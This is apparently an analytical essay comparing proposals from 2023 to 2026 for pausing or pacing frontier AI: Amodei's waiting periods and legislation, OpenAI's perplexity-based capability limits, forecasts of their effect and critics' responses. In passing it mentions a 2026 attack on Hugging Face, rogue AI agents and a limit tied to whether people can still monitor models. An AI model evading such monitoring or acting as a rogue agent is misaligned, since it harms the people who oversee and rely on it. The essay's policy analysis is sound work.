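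OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) had already proposed an international authority that could inspect advanced AI projects and require audits. It also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, which is close to what Amodei now calls pacing.

Later that year *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) set out a more detailed scheme:

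1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

The paper cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Working out a procedure for such pauses did not require a model stronger than GPT-4, and a six-month halt would have tested whether developers could agree on one and check that others followed it.

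But time alone would not have been enough. The staff letter of July 2026 came more than three years after the 2023 letter, and its signatories still found that the world had no tools for slowing AI together. Governments could have built those tools while development continued, but mostly did not. A pause in 2023 might have achieved just as little unless it had made the task more urgent. Amodei asked what people would have done with the time. Building these tools would have been a good answer in 2023, but there is little evidence that governments would have done it.

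### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

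These rules would cover the places where the failures of 2026 happened. A law that applied only to released products would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period. A developer that built a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a shorter version of the same rule.

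The table shows how a waiting period would limit the number of models a developer could build in a year, assuming work on each model cannot begin until the previous one is available to help.

| Time to build a model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
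| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If AI cut the building time from 120 days to 10, a developer with no waiting period could produce twelve times as many models a year. With a 90-day wait, it could produce only about twice as many. The rule would therefore slow developers most when progress was fastest. But staff would keep using the older model while they waited, so the rule would slow them less than the table suggests.

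Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident had forced the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of the post, Roger Dearnaley, noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to working on safety.

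Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the stopping premise than OpenAI's first pause, which came soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, but he said the company was not reacting to one. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training under certain conditions, so nothing in its own policy is known to have required the delay. It can also end the delay when it chooses.

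### OpenAI's proposal for limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

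They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits based on this measure a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability *p* that it assigns to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. For *N* words:

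Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the probabilities for four words are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty is equal to that of an even choice among 2.8 words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower scores are better.

Developers can calculate perplexity for very different models and compare the results, provided they use the same text and no model has trained on it. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while much of a current model's ability comes from later training in reasoning and tool use, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack computers. The score also does not show how a model compares with people, although OpenAI wants to set its limits relative to people. Altman and Brockman partly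 allowed for this by making the first threshold depend on whether people could still monitor what models did.

They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity lose control of its own future. Constantin reported that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Until somebody settles those points, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping its commitment.

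In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that can rise could still constrain developers, as a speed limit does even if it is later changed. But Downes was right about the proposal as OpenAI published it, because it gave no number that developers would have to stay under. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman for expressing alarm about something he could change.

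### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Most of the delay is made up because Anthropic postponed one kind of work and continued the rest of its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, then start the postponed run from a better position. Other developers also continue their work. Amodei may still be right that the delay hurts Anthropic considerably, even if it doesn't delay the technology much, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

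The forecasters expected the waiting periods to have a larger effect. They predicted that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

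Even the largest of these figures is less than half a year, and Amodei considered an extra year the lower end of a useful slowdown. Governments would have to gain the rest by slowing progress in other ways, such as blocking models that passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Lifland preferred a cap on the computing power that developers may use for AI research. Under Amodei's approach, officials must decide whether each model's safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thought the science of risk assessment was too weak to prevent disputes over those decisions. He still wanted governments to be able to block a model, because he trusted companies less.

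### Critics who want a longer slowdown

The larger disagreement is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", and hoped that a year or two would make a great difference. Lifland and his colleagues thought it would take many years to learn to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI doing some of the research.

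If they are right, the United States cannot solve the problem by slowing down alone. Amodei estimated that US developers rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. If a country with a nine-month lead took eighteen extra months, it would end up nine months behind, unless its rival slowed down too or export controls on chips widened the gap. Even Amodei's shorter slowdown would probably depend on one of these.

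The AI Futures Project therefore recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused, US developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. A reader of Belrose's essay had also suggested in 2023 that a national pause could come before an international agreement and help bring it about.

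Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the assumption that careful management and moderate caution would be enough. Amodei believes Anthropic improves the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei acknowledged that this effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was also encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even the best practices in this race were "woefully inadequate". He pointed out that a company can, by Amodei's account, influence its rivals without being ahead of them.

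Mowshowitz supported much of the proposed legislation. He agreed with Amodei that federal rules should not stop states from passing stricter ones, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it obeyed the law.

### The remaining arguments for continuing

Pachocki thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. Developers would need powerful, aligned systems to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. He warned against using this need as "an excuse for recklessness".

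The argument is strongest against a halt by one responsible company, whose models would fall behind those of attackers. If every developer stopped at the same level, the attackers' best models would stop improving, and defenders could keep repairing software with the models they had. Pachocki himself described a "narrow window" in which people could use the best available models to secure critical systems. A joint halt would lengthen that window, but it would not help against somebody who kept training in secret, so the need for defence is also a reason to require verification.

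In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. If he is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a year's delay would mean that many people died of illnesses AI would otherwise have cured in time.

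But pacing also delays those benefits. If a slowdown is worth delaying medical advances by a year or two, a pause of the same length would be too, unless it improved safety less. A developer can also use existing models for medical research while training is halted. The argument from these benefits is strongest against a pause that lasts decades or never ends.

The Trump administration opposed slowing down at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei had also cited concern about rivals in arguing against a pause, but the administration applied it to slower progress too. The objection is weaker against a slowdown of a few weeks, which would preserve most of the US lead, and against an agreement that includes China.

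The administration did accept some cooperation. Amodei credited it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

Others objected to Amodei's wish for more regulation. In August, Kahn reported that the investor David Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that some people in Silicon Valley think all regulation slows technology, while many outside it see regulation as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple and that a rule's effect depended on what it required.

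### How pacing differs from a pause

Amodei wants developers to keep training models and to take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. But the training delay and waiting period he proposes are themselves short pauses in particular kinds of work.

Over a year, repeated short halts have much the same effect on capability as steady slow progress. A developer that alternates three months of work with three months of pause will finish the year about where it would have been if it had worked at half speed throughout. Either approach could also build up an overhang, so a supporter of pacing has to plan for that danger and cannot treat it as a decisive objection to pausing.

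Pacing has one advantage over a long halt that matters to the learning premise. Researchers would periodically receive new models, each only somewhat stronger than the last, and could check whether their methods still worked. In a long halt they would study the same generation throughout, though by Amodei's own description of current models, they would still have things to learn for some time.

A halt is probably easier to verify than a slower pace. If an agreement bans training above a certain amount of computing power, inspectors need to find only one run over the limit to prove a violation. To enforce a slower pace, they must measure how quickly capability is growing and agree on how much growth is too much. Perplexity is an early attempt at such a measure.

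The two policies also differ in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Under the 2023 letter, developers would have stopped and worked out their safety rules during the halt, whereas under Amodei's plan they continue unless a model fails an assessment or a government blocks it. That difference disappears if regulators require proof of safety before each step and no developer can supply it. Pacing would then become a pause with no fixed end, even if its supporters had expected a short one. Amodei accepts this in principle, since he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that people could build AI safely. The company warned in 2023 that the evidence for such a conclusion might be hard to recognise.
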